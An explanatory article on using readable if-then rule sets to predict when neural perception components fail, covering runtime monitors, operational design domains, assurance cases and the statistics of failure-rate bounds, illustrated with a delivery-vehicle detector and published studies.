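# Transparent rule sets as runtime safety monitors and as evidence in assurance cases

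## What learned components, runtime monitors and assurance cases are

Transparent rule sets are short lists of if-then statements that predict when a learned component will be right or wrong. A learned component is a system part whose behaviour comes from data. In most work on such rules, it is a neural network that interprets camera images. "Transparent" means a person can read and check the whole decision logic. Engineers learn the rules from records of the component's successes and failures. They can use the rules before deployment as evidence of where the component is reliable, and during operation as a runtime monitor, which runs beside the component and raises an alarm when its output should not be trusted.

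A small delivery vehicle might have a camera and a neural network, called the detector, that draws a box around each person it finds in view. The detector finds almost everyone by day but begins to miss people at dusk. The steering software works only from the boxes, so the vehicle keeps driving when the detector misses someone.

### Why reading the code and testing are not enough

In ordinary software, an engineer could look for the lines that deal with poor light, but the detector has no such lines. Its code consists of routines for multiplying and adding, which are much the same whether the network finds people or tumours. Its response to an image taken at dusk depends on millions of numbers set by training. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a largely industrial working group, traces much of the difficulty of certification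 to the fact that learned components get their behaviour from data instead of from instructions, as classical programs do.

Testing every possible input is infeasible. The number of possible colour images of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has more than two million digits. Nearly all of those images are noise that a tester could ignore, but the realistic ones, covering every street, coat, posture and lamp, are still too many for any test budget. For this reason, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 136 studies in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, treat monitoring as an extension of testing into operation.

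*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists two further obstacles. Nobody has a full specification of "person" in terms of pixels, so the network can't be proved correct against one. Neural networks are also often overconfident. The detector can give a wrong answer a high score, which makes the score a poor warning of errors.

### What a monitor does and where it can sit

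A runtime monitor compares measurements with a criterion and either lets the detector's output through or raises an alarm. It does not repair the detector. After an alarm, the vehicle goes into a fallback, such as slowing to walking pace, handing over to a person or switching to a simpler function. A missed failure is a detector error that triggers no alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm on an image that the detector handled correctly.

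Engineers can attach a monitor at the network's input, inside the network, or at its output. An input monitor uses the image or separate measurements of the operating conditions, such as weather, light, scene, altitude and image contrast. For the delivery vehicle, it could use the average brightness of the image or a light sensor on the roof. An input monitor is easier to develop separately because it is independent of the network. But Ferreira and colleagues point out that it is hard to anticipate which inputs will make a network fail without knowing anything about that particular network. For example, two detectors can start to fail at quite different light levels.

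A monitor inside the network compares the network's internal activity, the values its hidden units take while it processes an image, with patterns that engineers recorded on known images. These values reflect strengths and weaknesses specific to that network. It is hard to choose which layer to monitor and how. In the work that Ferreira and colleagues surveyed, different layers and methods did best on different datasets, and no settled guidance had emerged.

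Output monitors use the boxes and confidence scores. They need little computation, but the same survey found that score-based methods seem to do worse at catching a model's actual errors than at catching unfamiliar inputs. They are particularly weak on the dusk problem, because a missed person leaves no box and so no score to inspect. Checking across successive frames helps a little, since a box that vanishes from one frame to the next is suspicious, but this only works if the detector found the person at least once.

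### The simple function behind the complex one

The idea of guarding a complex function with a simple one comes from control engineering. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". The usual form is the Simplex architecture, which combines a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple verified controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

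Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. Suppose a team has proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove a fast one. It can still use the fast program with a small verified guard, which lets the program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the result is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The combination always sorts correctly, whatever the fast program does. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller is backed up by a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The backup can be simpler still, as in Auto GCAS, an aircraft system that prevents collisions with the ground using a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre (*Run Time Assurance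 for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

Sorting is easy to monitor because checking an answer is much easier than producing one. People detection has no such check, since anything that could confirm that the street is empty would itself be a people detector. Sha faced a milder version of this problem in control, where a monitor often cannot establish whether a command is correct. He used a weaker check: whether the state after the command would still lie within the stability margin. A rule about operating conditions is also a weaker check. It tests whether the image is of a kind on which the detector is usually right, not whether the detector's answer on this image is right.

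In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) discuss aircraft monitors that use an independent sensor to measure conditions known to degrade a neural network, such as low light for a network trained on images taken in good visibility. They caution that engineers must understand the causes of poor performance with the rigour demanded by the monitor's assurance level, which in these designs is higher than the network's. For the most critical functions, current aviation processes would also require the monitor to detect every failure condition of the network under all operating conditions, and they find it unclear whether this is achievable. Many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned, so they raise the same verification problem as the network. This is a large part of the appeal of rules that a person can read, though a readable rule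 may still be wrong.

### The operational design domain and the region where the detector works

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions in which a system or component is specified to work. The term comes from automated driving. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition from the industry standard SAE J3016 and mentions restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has since adapted the term to individual learned components. For the delivery vehicle, the ODD might be "paved streets, no snow, from sunrise until one hour after sunset". For the detector alone, engineers could also define it by ranges of image brightness and contrast, and the two descriptions need not match exactly.

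An ODD records what the designers intend, which may differ from what the detector achieves. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish between inputs inside the ODD, inputs that resemble the training data, and inputs in the "model scope", on which one particular model is acceptably accurate. A dusk image can lie inside the ODD and resemble thousands of training images, yet the detector may still fail on it. The detector may also succeed on an image unlike any in its training set. Rules learned from successes and failures are attempts to describe the model scope in readable terms.

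### One rule in three forms

Let brightness be the average pixel value of an image, from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and let contrast be the standard deviation of the pixel values. An invented rule for the detector, in its plain form, is:

*If brightness is at least 60 and contrast is at least 20, then the detector will find the person.*

The same rule can be written as a path through a decision tree. The tree first tests whether brightness is at least 60. If it isn't, the prediction is "unreliable". If it is, the tree tests whether contrast is at least 20, and if so, the prediction is "reliable". The conditions along the path to "reliable" make up the plain rule. Every image follows exactly one path through a tree. In a loose list of rules, two rules may give different predictions for the same image, or none may apply, so the list needs an order of priority and a default.

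A fuzzy rule replaces the sharp thresholds with degrees of membership between 0 and 1. "Bright" might have degree 0 up to a brightness of 40, degree 1 from 80 up, and rise linearly in between. "Clear contrast" might rise in the same way from 0 at a contrast of 10 to 1 at 30. An image with brightness 70 and contrast 22 is then bright to degree (70 − 40)/40 = 0.75 and has clear contrast to degree (22 − 10)/20 = 0.6. A common way to combine the two with "and" is to take the smaller degree, so the rule holds to degree 0.6.

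An alarm is still either on or off, so someone must choose a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, this fuzzy rule accepts exactly the same images as the plain rule, because both degrees reach 0.5 at the old thresholds of 60 and 20. The fuzzy form makes a difference when the vehicle can respond gradually, say by slowing down as the light fades, or when several rules contribute to one verdict. The fuzzy rule takes more effort to check, because the reader must also check the membership curves.

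### Coverage and rule error

Suppose the team collects 1,000 new images, each with one person in it, and labels where the person is. Fresh labelled data of this kind, which played no part in learning the rules and from which the team estimates each rule's failure rate, are calibration data. The invented counts are:

| | Person found | Person missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule satisfied, no alarm | 686 | 14 | 700 |
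| Rule not satisfied, alarm | 204 | 96 | 300 |
| Total | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

Coverage is the share of relevant cases that satisfy the rule. If all 1,000 images are relevant and 700 satisfy the rule, coverage is 70%. Rule error is the share of the rule's predictions that are wrong. The rule predicted success for those 700 images and was wrong on 14, so its error is 2%, compared with a miss rate of 11% for the detector overall.

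Both measures depend on the denominator, and published studies do not all choose the same one. The rule captures 686 of the detector's 890 successes, a coverage of 77%. Of the detector's 110 errors, 14 pass without an alarm, or almost 13%. The false alarms are the 204 images in the lower left of the table, more than two thirds of all alarms.

A stricter rule usually has lower error but also lower coverage. If the team raised the brightness threshold from 60 to 90, perhaps 500 images would still satisfy the rule, with 2 misses among them. Rule error would fall to 0.4% and coverage to 50%.

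### Predicting the network's answer and predicting its mistakes

These rule sets are easy to confuse with surrogates, which are also readable models. A surrogate is a simple model that takes an image, or some measured features of it, and imitates the network's prediction. Its makers judge it by how often it agrees with the network, so a perfect surrogate would repeat all of the network's mistakes without warning of any of them. For example, if the detector misses a pedestrian in an image taken at dusk, a good surrogate also outputs "no person", while a good reliability rule outputs "the detector is likely to be wrong here".

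Surrogates and reliability predictors also need different data. To build a surrogate, a team needs only images and the network's outputs, which it can generate without limit. To build a predictor of when the network is right, the team also needs the correct answer for each image, which usually requires human labelling. The subject here is reliability predictors, not surrogates. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) describes monitors of this kind, which are trained on past examples of success and failure.

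### From counts to an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Regulators increasingly ask for safety cases. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, and those rules centre on a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

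Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems with learned parts, work with claims, arguments and evidence. A claim asserts that the system, or a part of it, has some property. Evidence is factual, and an argument links the evidence to the claim. They note that the claim everyone wants, along the lines of "the system is adequately safe", is too vague for any evidence to bear on directly, so the authors of a case break it down into smaller ones. For the delivery vehicle, one small piece near the bottom might be:

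- Claim: when brightness is at least 60 and contrast at least 20, the detector misses at most 4% of people.
- Argument: the test images are representative of the streets and light in which the vehicle will drive, and nobody used them to train the detector or to learn the rule, so the miss rate on them is a fair guide to the miss rate in service.
- Evidence: in 700 test images that satisfy the rule, the detector missed 14 people.

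The claim allows a 4% miss rate, although the test found 2%, because a somewhat worse detector could have missed only 14 of 700 by luck. The size of this margin depends on the upper bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the counts at a stated confidence level. The argument linking the test to the claim matters at least as much as the numbers. If all the images came from one town in one dry autumn, the claim could be false even though the count was correct.

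### One rule set, two uses

In the assurance case, the conditions on brightness and contrast limit the claim to the region where the evidence supports it. In operation, the monitor checks the same conditions on every frame, using two measurements and two comparisons, and raises an alarm when either condition fails. The assurance case depends on the monitor, because without it the vehicle would keep driving at dusk relying on a claimed miss rate of 2%, although the detector missed 96 of the 300 people (32%) in the images outside the rule. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly describes the purpose of a Simplex-style layer as allowing a learned controller that remains unverified to act only while the assumptions behind its safety continue to hold.

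The monitor in turn depends on the earlier counts from the calibration data. Nobody labels the frames as they arrive, so the vehicle cannot measure its miss rate as it drives, and the chance of a miss when there is no alarm has to be estimated from those counts. The best threshold for the monitor can also differ from the best one for the assurance case. A brightness threshold of 90 would allow a much stronger claim than one of 60, but the vehicle would go into its fallback in half of the scenes containing a person, mostly when the detector was working well.

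## What the test counts behind a rule can prove

In the delivery-vehicle example, the detector missed 14 of the 700 people in images that satisfied the rule, a miss rate of 2%. The limit claimed in the assurance case was higher, to leave a margin. The margin needed depends on the number of test cases and how the team collected them.

### Growing and calibrating the tree

The uncertainty wrapper turns such counts into limits. Michael Kläs and a colleague at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, introduced it in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019). A wrapper leaves the learned component unchanged and attaches an uncertainty to each output, which is an upper bound on the probability that the output is wrong under the current conditions. A German specification of January 2024 uses wrappers as an implementation example, according to Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC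 92005*. Kläs was deputy chairman of the group that wrote the specification.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes a wrapper for a network that recognises traffic signs. The researchers started with 1,307 series of photographs, each taken from a car approaching one sign, and added nine types of simulated defect, such as rain, darkness, haze and dirt on the lens. For every image, they knew the conditions and whether the network had named the sign correctly.

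CART, a standard algorithm, grew the decision tree from part of these records. It tries many yes-or-no questions about the conditions, keeps the one that best separates successes from failures, and repeats this within each of the two groups. Groß and colleagues measured separation with the Gini index, which for a group with failure rate p equals 2p(1 − p). The index is zero when a group contains only successes or only failures. In the delivery-vehicle example, the detector misses 11% of people overall, which gives an index of 0.196. The rule splits the images into a group of 700 with an index of 0.039 and a group of 300 with an index of 0.435. Their weighted average is 0.158, which is lower than 0.196, so the split helps.

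Without a limit, the algorithm would keep splitting the data until each final group, or leaf, held only a handful of cases, and the tree would mostly describe chance patterns in the training set. Groß and colleagues allowed at most eight questions in a row, which permits up to 256 leaves. They then passed fresh calibration images through the tree, cut it back until every leaf held at least 200 of them, and computed an upper bound for each leaf at 99.9% confidence.

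These bounds use the failure rates in the calibration data, not those in the training data. The calibration data have to resemble actual use, so the team drew realistic combinations of conditions from German weather records and street maps. The training data only have to show where the failure rate changes. Their failure rates would be misleading as bounds, because the training set contained every defect at low, medium and high intensity, which is far more bad weather than a car normally meets.

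### The exact bound

Suppose a leaf holds n independent calibration cases, and the component failed on k of them. The exact binomial upper bound U at confidence C is the failure rate at which a record this good would have a probability of only 1 − C:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) (n choose i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 1 − C

If the true rate were above U, a record this good would be even less likely. For 14 misses in 700, the bound is 3.1% at 95% confidence, 3.6% at 99% and 4.2% at 99.9%, so the earlier claim of "at most 4%" holds at 99% confidence but not at 99.9%. Confidence of 99% means that if the team repeated the whole exercise many times with new data, the bound would be at or above the true rate in at least 99% of the repetitions.

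With no failures, only the first term of the sum remains, so (1 − U)ⁿ = 1 − C and

U = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n)

If a rule has no failures in n test cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Three hundred cases without a failure therefore support a claim that the rate is below about 1%, and a claim of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 such cases. If one case fails, the 1 in 10,000 claim needs roughly 47,000 cases in total.

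By the same formula, a minimum leaf size determines the lowest uncertainty that a leaf of that size can receive. A leaf with 200 images can't receive an uncertainty below 3.4% at 99.9% confidence, even if the network classified every image correctly. The lowest uncertainty that Groß and colleagues reported, 0.72%, must come from a leaf with at least 956 images. That figure applied to 65.9% of cases in a version of the system that took a majority vote over successive images of the same sign.

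Many engineers know a simpler formula, the normal approximation, which puts a margin proportional to √(g(1 − g)/n) around the observed failure rate g. When g is zero, the margin is also zero, so the formula gives a failure rate of exactly 0% whether the team tested 30,000 cases or three. This flaw matters most because records with no failures are the ones people want to put into an assurance case. The approximation is also poor just above zero. For one failure in 300, it gives a 95% upper limit of 0.9%, while the exact bound is about 1.6%.

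Hoeffding's inequality, another general formula, errs in the other direction. It is valid but requires far more cases than necessary because it doesn't use the fact that failures are rare. For a claim of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, it requires about 150 million clean cases, while the exact bound requires 30,000. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) recommends it for working out in advance how many samples a certificate needs. The paper's example, a target of one failure in a billion at 99% confidence, would require about 2 × 10¹⁸ clean cases. Even the exact bound would require 4.6 billion, too many to establish such a rate for a camera network by counting labelled images.

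### Leaving room for conditions nobody tested

A leaf's bound applies only to the kind of use that the calibration data represent. The wrapper also estimates the probability that the component is operating outside its intended scope. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, apply this approach to a component that detects stop signs on German roads. They want to show, at 99.99% confidence, that it misses at most 0.2% of stop signs. To meet that target on 100,000 test images, each containing a stop sign, the component must miss fewer than 149.

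But the car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, that the component always fails there. If u is the bound within the scope and s the probability of being outside it, the total is

u(1 − s) + s

They take s = 0.05% for illustration. The component must then achieve about 0.15% within the scope, which allows just over 100 misses. The value s is much weaker evidence than u, because it comes partly from records of past vehicle locations and partly from expert judgement. It also grows as operating conditions become less like the test data. During operation, a wrapper can check simple boundaries such as GPS coordinates. Fraunhofer IESE's *Using statistical distance measures for evaluating scope compliance at runtime (Part 1)* describes a more general check for situations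 that the training data did not cover.

### The cost of smoothing a sharp threshold

A tree can give very different uncertainties to nearly identical scenes. If it splits on distance at 15 metres, pedestrians at 14.9 and 15.1 metres fall into different leaves. The bounds remain valid as averages over each leaf, but the jump between them is hard to justify physically, and a noisy distance sensor would make the monitor's output switch back and forth near the threshold.

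*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) tested five smoother alternatives. A random forest averages many ordinary trees. A fuzzy tree sends a case down several branches at once, with weights that change gradually, and a soft tree does the same with S-shaped curves. A fuzzy forest averages several fuzzy trees, and a bagged soft tree averages several soft trees.

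The team drove a simulated car through a town in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and recorded pedestrians up to 25 metres away in varied weather. They ran YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, to detect the pedestrians. A detection counted as correct if its box and the true box overlapped by at least 25% of their combined area. This gave about 1.2 million cases for training, 402,040 for calibration and 400,884 for evaluation. The team randomly assigned whole simulated sequences to either calibration or evaluation, so that no sequence contributed cases to both. They calibrated at 99.99% confidence.

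The comparison of methods uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower scores are better, and always predicting the overall failure rate would have scored 0.203. Overconfidence is the part of the score that comes from underestimating the failure rate.

| Method | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 0.122 | 0.0000007 |
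| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.059 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.076 |
| Fuzzy forest | 0.138 | 0.086 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.107 |
| Bagged soft tree | 0.163 | 0.108 |

Only the random forest beat the ordinary tree on the Brier score, and the difference was small. Gerber and colleagues conclude that the choice is a trade-off, and they think the forest's overconfidence is, in many cases, a reason not to use it.

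But the overconfidence column may exaggerate the gap. The usual calculation groups cases that received the same estimate and compares that estimate with the group's failure rate. An ordinary tree produces a few large groups, while a smooth model gives almost every case its own estimate. A group may then hold a single case, with a failure rate of 0 or 1, so any estimate in between looks badly calibrated. The soft trees' other component scores fit this explanation. The Brier score itself does not depend on the grouping, and the ordinary tree still scores better on it than all the fuzzy and soft versions.

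Smoothing also makes the rules harder to check. Each estimate in an ordinary tree comes from a single path, but in a fuzzy tree with eight levels, up to 256 leaves may contribute. Because a case no longer belongs to a single leaf, there is no plain count of failures to put into the binomial formula. Fuzzy rules for driving scenes have the same problem.

### When the counts mislead

The binomial formula assumes that the team fixed the rule before looking at the data, and that the cases are independent and come from the conditions of use. Teams often break these assumptions, and the resulting bound looks just as precise as a sound one.

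Rule learning favors rules with few failures in the data, so a chosen rule's failure rate on that data tends to be lower than its true rate. Suppose there are 500 candidate rules, each with a true failure rate of 5% and each satisfied by its own 100 cases. Any one rule has a 0.6% chance of showing no failures, but there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 500 shows none. If the team picks that rule and applies the formula to the same 100 cases, it gets an upper bound of 3%, well below the true rate. Fresh calibration data remove this bias as long as the team does not start choosing rules again. The team can still prune leaves because they contain too few calibration cases, since that decision ignores which cases were failures, but dropping or redrawing leaves because they contain too many failures would bring the bias back.

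Even with fresh data, making many claims at once raises the chance that at least one is wrong. Each bound at 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so on average one in twenty could be wrong. To be 95% confident in twenty bounds together, a team can divide the 5% risk equally among the rules and compute each bound at 99.75% confidence. A 1% claim then needs 597 clean cases per rule instead of 299. If only 2% of scenes satisfy a rule, collecting 597 cases means labelling about 30,000 scenes. By the same arithmetic, if a tree has 256 leaves and each leaf's bound holds with 99.9% confidence, the guaranteed confidence for all the leaves together is only about 74%.

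Video easily produces large counts that are weak evidence. Suppose a team has 300 clean frames from ten clips of 30 frames each. If the detector either finds the person throughout a clip or misses them throughout, the team has only ten independent cases, and the upper bound is 26%, not 1%. In real footage, errors within a clip are partly correlated. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of independent cases by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of frames per clip and r is the correlation between errors in the same clip. With m = 30 and r = 0.2, the 300 frames are equivalent to about 44 independent cases.

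Groß and colleagues saw the effect when they combined successive images of one sign. The simplest method multiplies the uncertainties as if the errors were independent, so two images with an 8% chance of error each would give 0.6%. But the errors are not independent, because haze or a dirty lens affects all the images alike. A majority vote over ten images was still wrong 3.7% of the time, and the multiplied estimates were overconfident at almost every level. Their calibration set works out at 109,760 images, but these come from 392 recorded approaches to signs, each reused with 28 sets of conditions. If every image counts as a separate case, the 99.9% bounds are probably too tight.

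The gap can be wider still in medicine. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) fitted wrappers to networks that identify types of blood cell, using 2,294,156 calibration measurements from 33 donors. That is plenty for estimating how the networks perform on those donors' cells, but if some people's blood is unusually hard to classify, the relevant sample size is 33. Even if the networks had done well on all 33 donors, we could conclude with 99% confidence only that they do badly on at most 13% of people.

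All 33 donors were also healthy, so the counts are weak evidence about patients. No sample size protects against a difference between test and use, even one as small as a change in the mix of conditions. Suppose the 700 images behind the delivery-vehicle rule include 560 midday scenes, with 4 misses, and 140 late-afternoon scenes, with 10. If the vehicle later does half its driving in the late afternoon, its miss rate under the rule will be 3.9%, above the 95% bound of 3.1%, although the detector has not changed.

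*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) deals with this by keeping separate counts for each situation, such as rain at night with low wind, and weighting them by how often each situation is likely to occur. If the mix of situations changes, only the weights need updating. In a test on an object detector trained on a large set of driving images, the separate estimates revealed local weaknesses and situations with hardly any data, which a single overall failure rate would hide. However, splitting the data leaves less evidence for each situation, and three conditions with two values each already make eight situations. The method also assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation, so it would still miss the effect of a new kind of street lamp.

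### Rules tuned to zero error

Researchers at Italy's National Research Council (CNR) instead tighten a rule's thresholds until it covers no failures. They use the Logic Learning Machine, a commercial rule learner. It divides each measurement's range into intervals, codes them as bit strings, searches for combinations that cover many cases of one class, and translates these into if-then rules. The rules may overlap, unlike the leaves of a decision tree.

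*CONFIDERAI* (Narteni, Carlevaro and colleagues, 2023) defines a rule's error as the share of all cases of the opposite class that satisfy the rule. By that definition, the delivery-vehicle rule has an error of 13%. The 2% figure uses a different denominator, and the two figures agree only when both are zero.

Zero observed error is easy to achieve and guarantees nothing by itself. If the team raises the brightness threshold until the last miss drops out, the rule will show no misses on those data, but the next miss may lie just inside the new threshold. The team cannot put the number of remaining cases into the zero-failure formula, because it used the failures to draw the boundary. *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2023), which is partly from the same group, criticises earlier rules with fixed error rates for ignoring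 the confidence interval.

Their alternative makes the tightening part of the statistics. It needs a family of regions that one parameter shrinks steadily, such as "brightness at least t" for rising t. The team fixes the family first and then takes n fresh cases. For each failure among them, it finds the value of t at which that case drops out, and it sets t to the largest of these values. If (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the resulting region satisfies

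Pr(a new case is a failure and lies in the region) ≤ ε

The required number of cases is the same as for a clean record, 299 for ε = 1% and δ = 5%. If the region is too small, a team can leave a few failures inside it, but it then needs more cases. With one convenient formula in the paper, about 2,240 cases are enough to allow up to 11 failures.

Carlevaro and colleagues describe the guarantee in words as the probability of failure given that a case lies in the region, but the formula bounds the probability that a case both lies in the region and fails. If the region contains only 10% of all cases, a 1% bound on this joint probability allows a failure rate of up to 10% inside the region. Someone deciding whether to trust the detector when there is no alarm needs the rate inside the region, which requires a separate count of the cases there. The paper's main examples of suitable models, such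 as support vector machines, are not readable rules, although a single adjustable threshold fits the scheme.

### Conformal scores for rules

Conformal prediction gives another kind of guarantee. It returns a set of possible answers instead of just one. It scores how badly each answer fits a case, finds a cut-off from n calibration cases, and keeps every answer that scores below the cut-off. If new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, the set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − ε. With two possible answers, the method can meet this guarantee by returning both when it can't rule out either.

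CONFIDERAI is a score of this type for rule sets. An answer fits well if the case lies deep inside accurate rules that predict it, and badly if the case is near a rule's edge or where rules with opposite predictions overlap. Narteni and colleagues tested it on ten datasets, from network attacks to heart disease, with 10,000 calibration cases each. Their rules predicted the event itself, but the same method could predict whether a detector is right. At ε = 1%, the error reached 2.5% on two datasets, one on aircraft engine wear and one on telescope signals, so the results do not quite support their statement that the average error stayed within ε in all cases.

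For a monitor, the more important limit is that the guarantee is an average over all cases and all possible calibration sets. It doesn't bound the error rate for a particular rule, or for the cases where the method gives a single answer. On the heart disease data at ε = 1%, the prediction sets missed the true answer in 1.2% of cases, close to the target. But 92.7% of the sets contained both possible answers and so could not be wrong. Nearly all the errors therefore fell among the 7.2% of cases with a single answer, and about 15% of those answers were wrong.

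Narteni and colleagues also collect the cases where the conformal method leaves only the critical answer, such as "disease", and learn new rules to describe them. For heart disease, the top original rule was "systolic blood pressure above 140", and 82% of its predictions were right. The top new rule had seven conditions and was right 89% of the time, but it captured 13% of the patients with the disease, compared with 22% for the original rule. The new rules only approximate the region that the conformal method found, and its guarantee does not apply to them. With ε set to 5%, between 62% and 98% of the new rule sets' critical predictions were correct, depending on the dataset. Before using such a rule in an assurance case, a team would still have to count the rule's failures on fresh data and apply the binomial bound.

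Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*. The wrapper gave more reliable probabilities for single answers, a task conformal prediction was not designed for. For sets of answers, a combination of the two adapted best to different conditions.

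## Rules about weather, light and scene, tested on recorded images

A bound on a rule's failure rate is only useful if the rule separates good conditions from bad ones. A team can test whether weather, light and scene predict a detector's mistakes by running the detector on recorded images and checking how well the rules separate its successes from its failures.

### A fuzzy monitor for driving images

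In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) learned fuzzy rules for the object detector YOLOv5 from BDD100K, a large public collection of driving images. They discarded images with undefined labels, leaving 6,127 for learning the rules and 2,626 for validation. For each image, they recorded eight attributes and whether the detector had missed an object. Weather, scene and time of day are labels from the dataset. The other five attributes describe the image itself: brightness, a contrast score, a clearness score, and yes-or-no flags for blur and low contrast.

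The learning algorithm, ALMMo, sorts the images into "data clouds", groups of images with similar conditions. Each cloud has a prototype, the average of its members' attributes. For each image in turn, the algorithm predicts whether the detector failed and then learns from the true answer, which gives a running measure of accuracy on new cases. If the image's conditions are close to an existing prototype, the image joins that cloud and shifts its average. Otherwise it starts a new cloud. The algorithm also merges or removes clouds according to how much they contribute to the predictions. An engineer can also supply a prototype by hand.

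An image with conditions o belongs to the cloud with prototype p to the degree

μ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²)

where ‖o − p‖ is the distance between the two and σ² is the average squared distance of the cloud's members from the prototype. Membership is 1 at the prototype, 0.5 at distance σ and 0.2 at distance 2σ, and it never reaches zero. This causes a problem, because the paper defines the set of conditions that a cloud covers as all those with membership above zero. Read literally, every cloud covers every image. The failure counts for individual clouds only make sense if each image counts towards its nearest prototype, or if there is a cut-off above zero.

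The distance also depends on how the attributes are scaled. Brightness can be above 100 while clearness is below 1, so without rescaling, brightness would account for almost all of the distance. Labels such as "snowy" also need a numerical code.

Each cloud gives one rule. If an image's conditions resemble the prototype, the rule calculates a weighted sum of the attributes, which determines whether it predicts a miss. A person can look at a typical image from the cloud and judge whether a detector might perform poorly on it. Checking the rule's prediction takes more work because, with one number per attribute and a constant, ten rules have 90 weights.

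Training produced ten rules. Eight predicted reliable detection, and their prototypes included a clear city street by day, an overcast one at dawn or dusk, and a snowy one by day. The other two predicted failure, and their prototypes were a clear city street at night and an overcast one by day. Oddly, the rules predict reliable detection on a snowy day but failure on an overcast one. A reviewer who can read the rules can at least notice this and ask whether the overcast-day rule reflects a real weakness or a quirk of the sample.

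### An operational design domain written from the rules

Salvi and colleagues turned the rules into an ODD in the format of ISO 34503, an international standard. The ODD allows four kinds of weather (clear, snowy, overcast and partly cloudy), two scenes (city street and highway) and three times of day (daytime, dawn or dusk, and night). It includes all 24 combinations of these conditions, but the eight reliable prototypes can represent at most eight of them. For example, a snowy highway at night is inside the ODD whether or not any prototype represents it.

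The ODD then excludes the two unreliable clouds:

| Applies to | Brightness | Contrast | Clearness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear city streets at night | 18.167 | 2.18 | 0.12 |
| Overcast city streets by day | 111.2 | 3.284 | 0.48 |

Each exclusion is a single point. Read literally, it would let through an image with a brightness of 18.2, and hardly any new image would match all three values. Salvi and colleagues mean to exclude conditions that belong to the prototype's cloud, but the ODD gives neither the cloud's spread nor a membership cut-off, so an engineer could not tell from it where the exclusion ends. An interval for each measurement or a stated radius for the prototype would solve this.

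The night-time exclusion has another weakness. The paper's example of a detector failure has the same three values, to within rounding, but is labelled "highway" and "daytime". If those labels are correct, the rules allow the same poor visibility in a scene where the detector failed.

The ODD contained 87% of the validation images. The two exclusions may not account for any of the remaining 13%, because the lists of allowed conditions also leave out rain, fog, tunnels and residential streets, all of which are labels in BDD100K. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that a single prototype may represent its cloud badly. They recommend larger labelled datasets and additional safeguards, and assume that a separate monitor detects when the vehicle leaves the ODD. They also use the clouds' failure rates in a safety case.

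### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The team tested the fuzzy rules as a runtime monitor inside the ODD with three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022). The framework scores what happens after each output of the learned component, both for safety and for progress with the mission. Safety gain is the average improvement in the safety score when the monitor is added. Residual hazard is the average shortfall in safety that remains compared with a perfect component. Availability cost is the average loss in the mission score that the monitor causes.

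In simulation, an evaluator can play the same scenario with and without the monitor and compare the outcomes, as Ferreira and colleagues note in their survey. With recorded images, nothing happens after the output, so the evaluator has to assign the scores. Salvi and colleagues gave a safety score of 0 to a missed failure and 1 to everything else, and a mission score of 0 to a false alarm and 1 to everything else. The measures then become simple shares of all images:

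- Safety gain = failures with an alarm / all images
- Residual hazard = missed failures / all images
- Availability cost = false alarms / all images

For the delivery-vehicle rule, they are 0.096, 0.014 and 0.204. Safety gain and residual hazard sum to 0.11, the detector's own miss rate, because every miss either triggers an alarm or does not. Guerin and colleagues derive the same identity for the general form. The sum depends only on the detector and the test images, so it must be the same for every monitor in a comparison.

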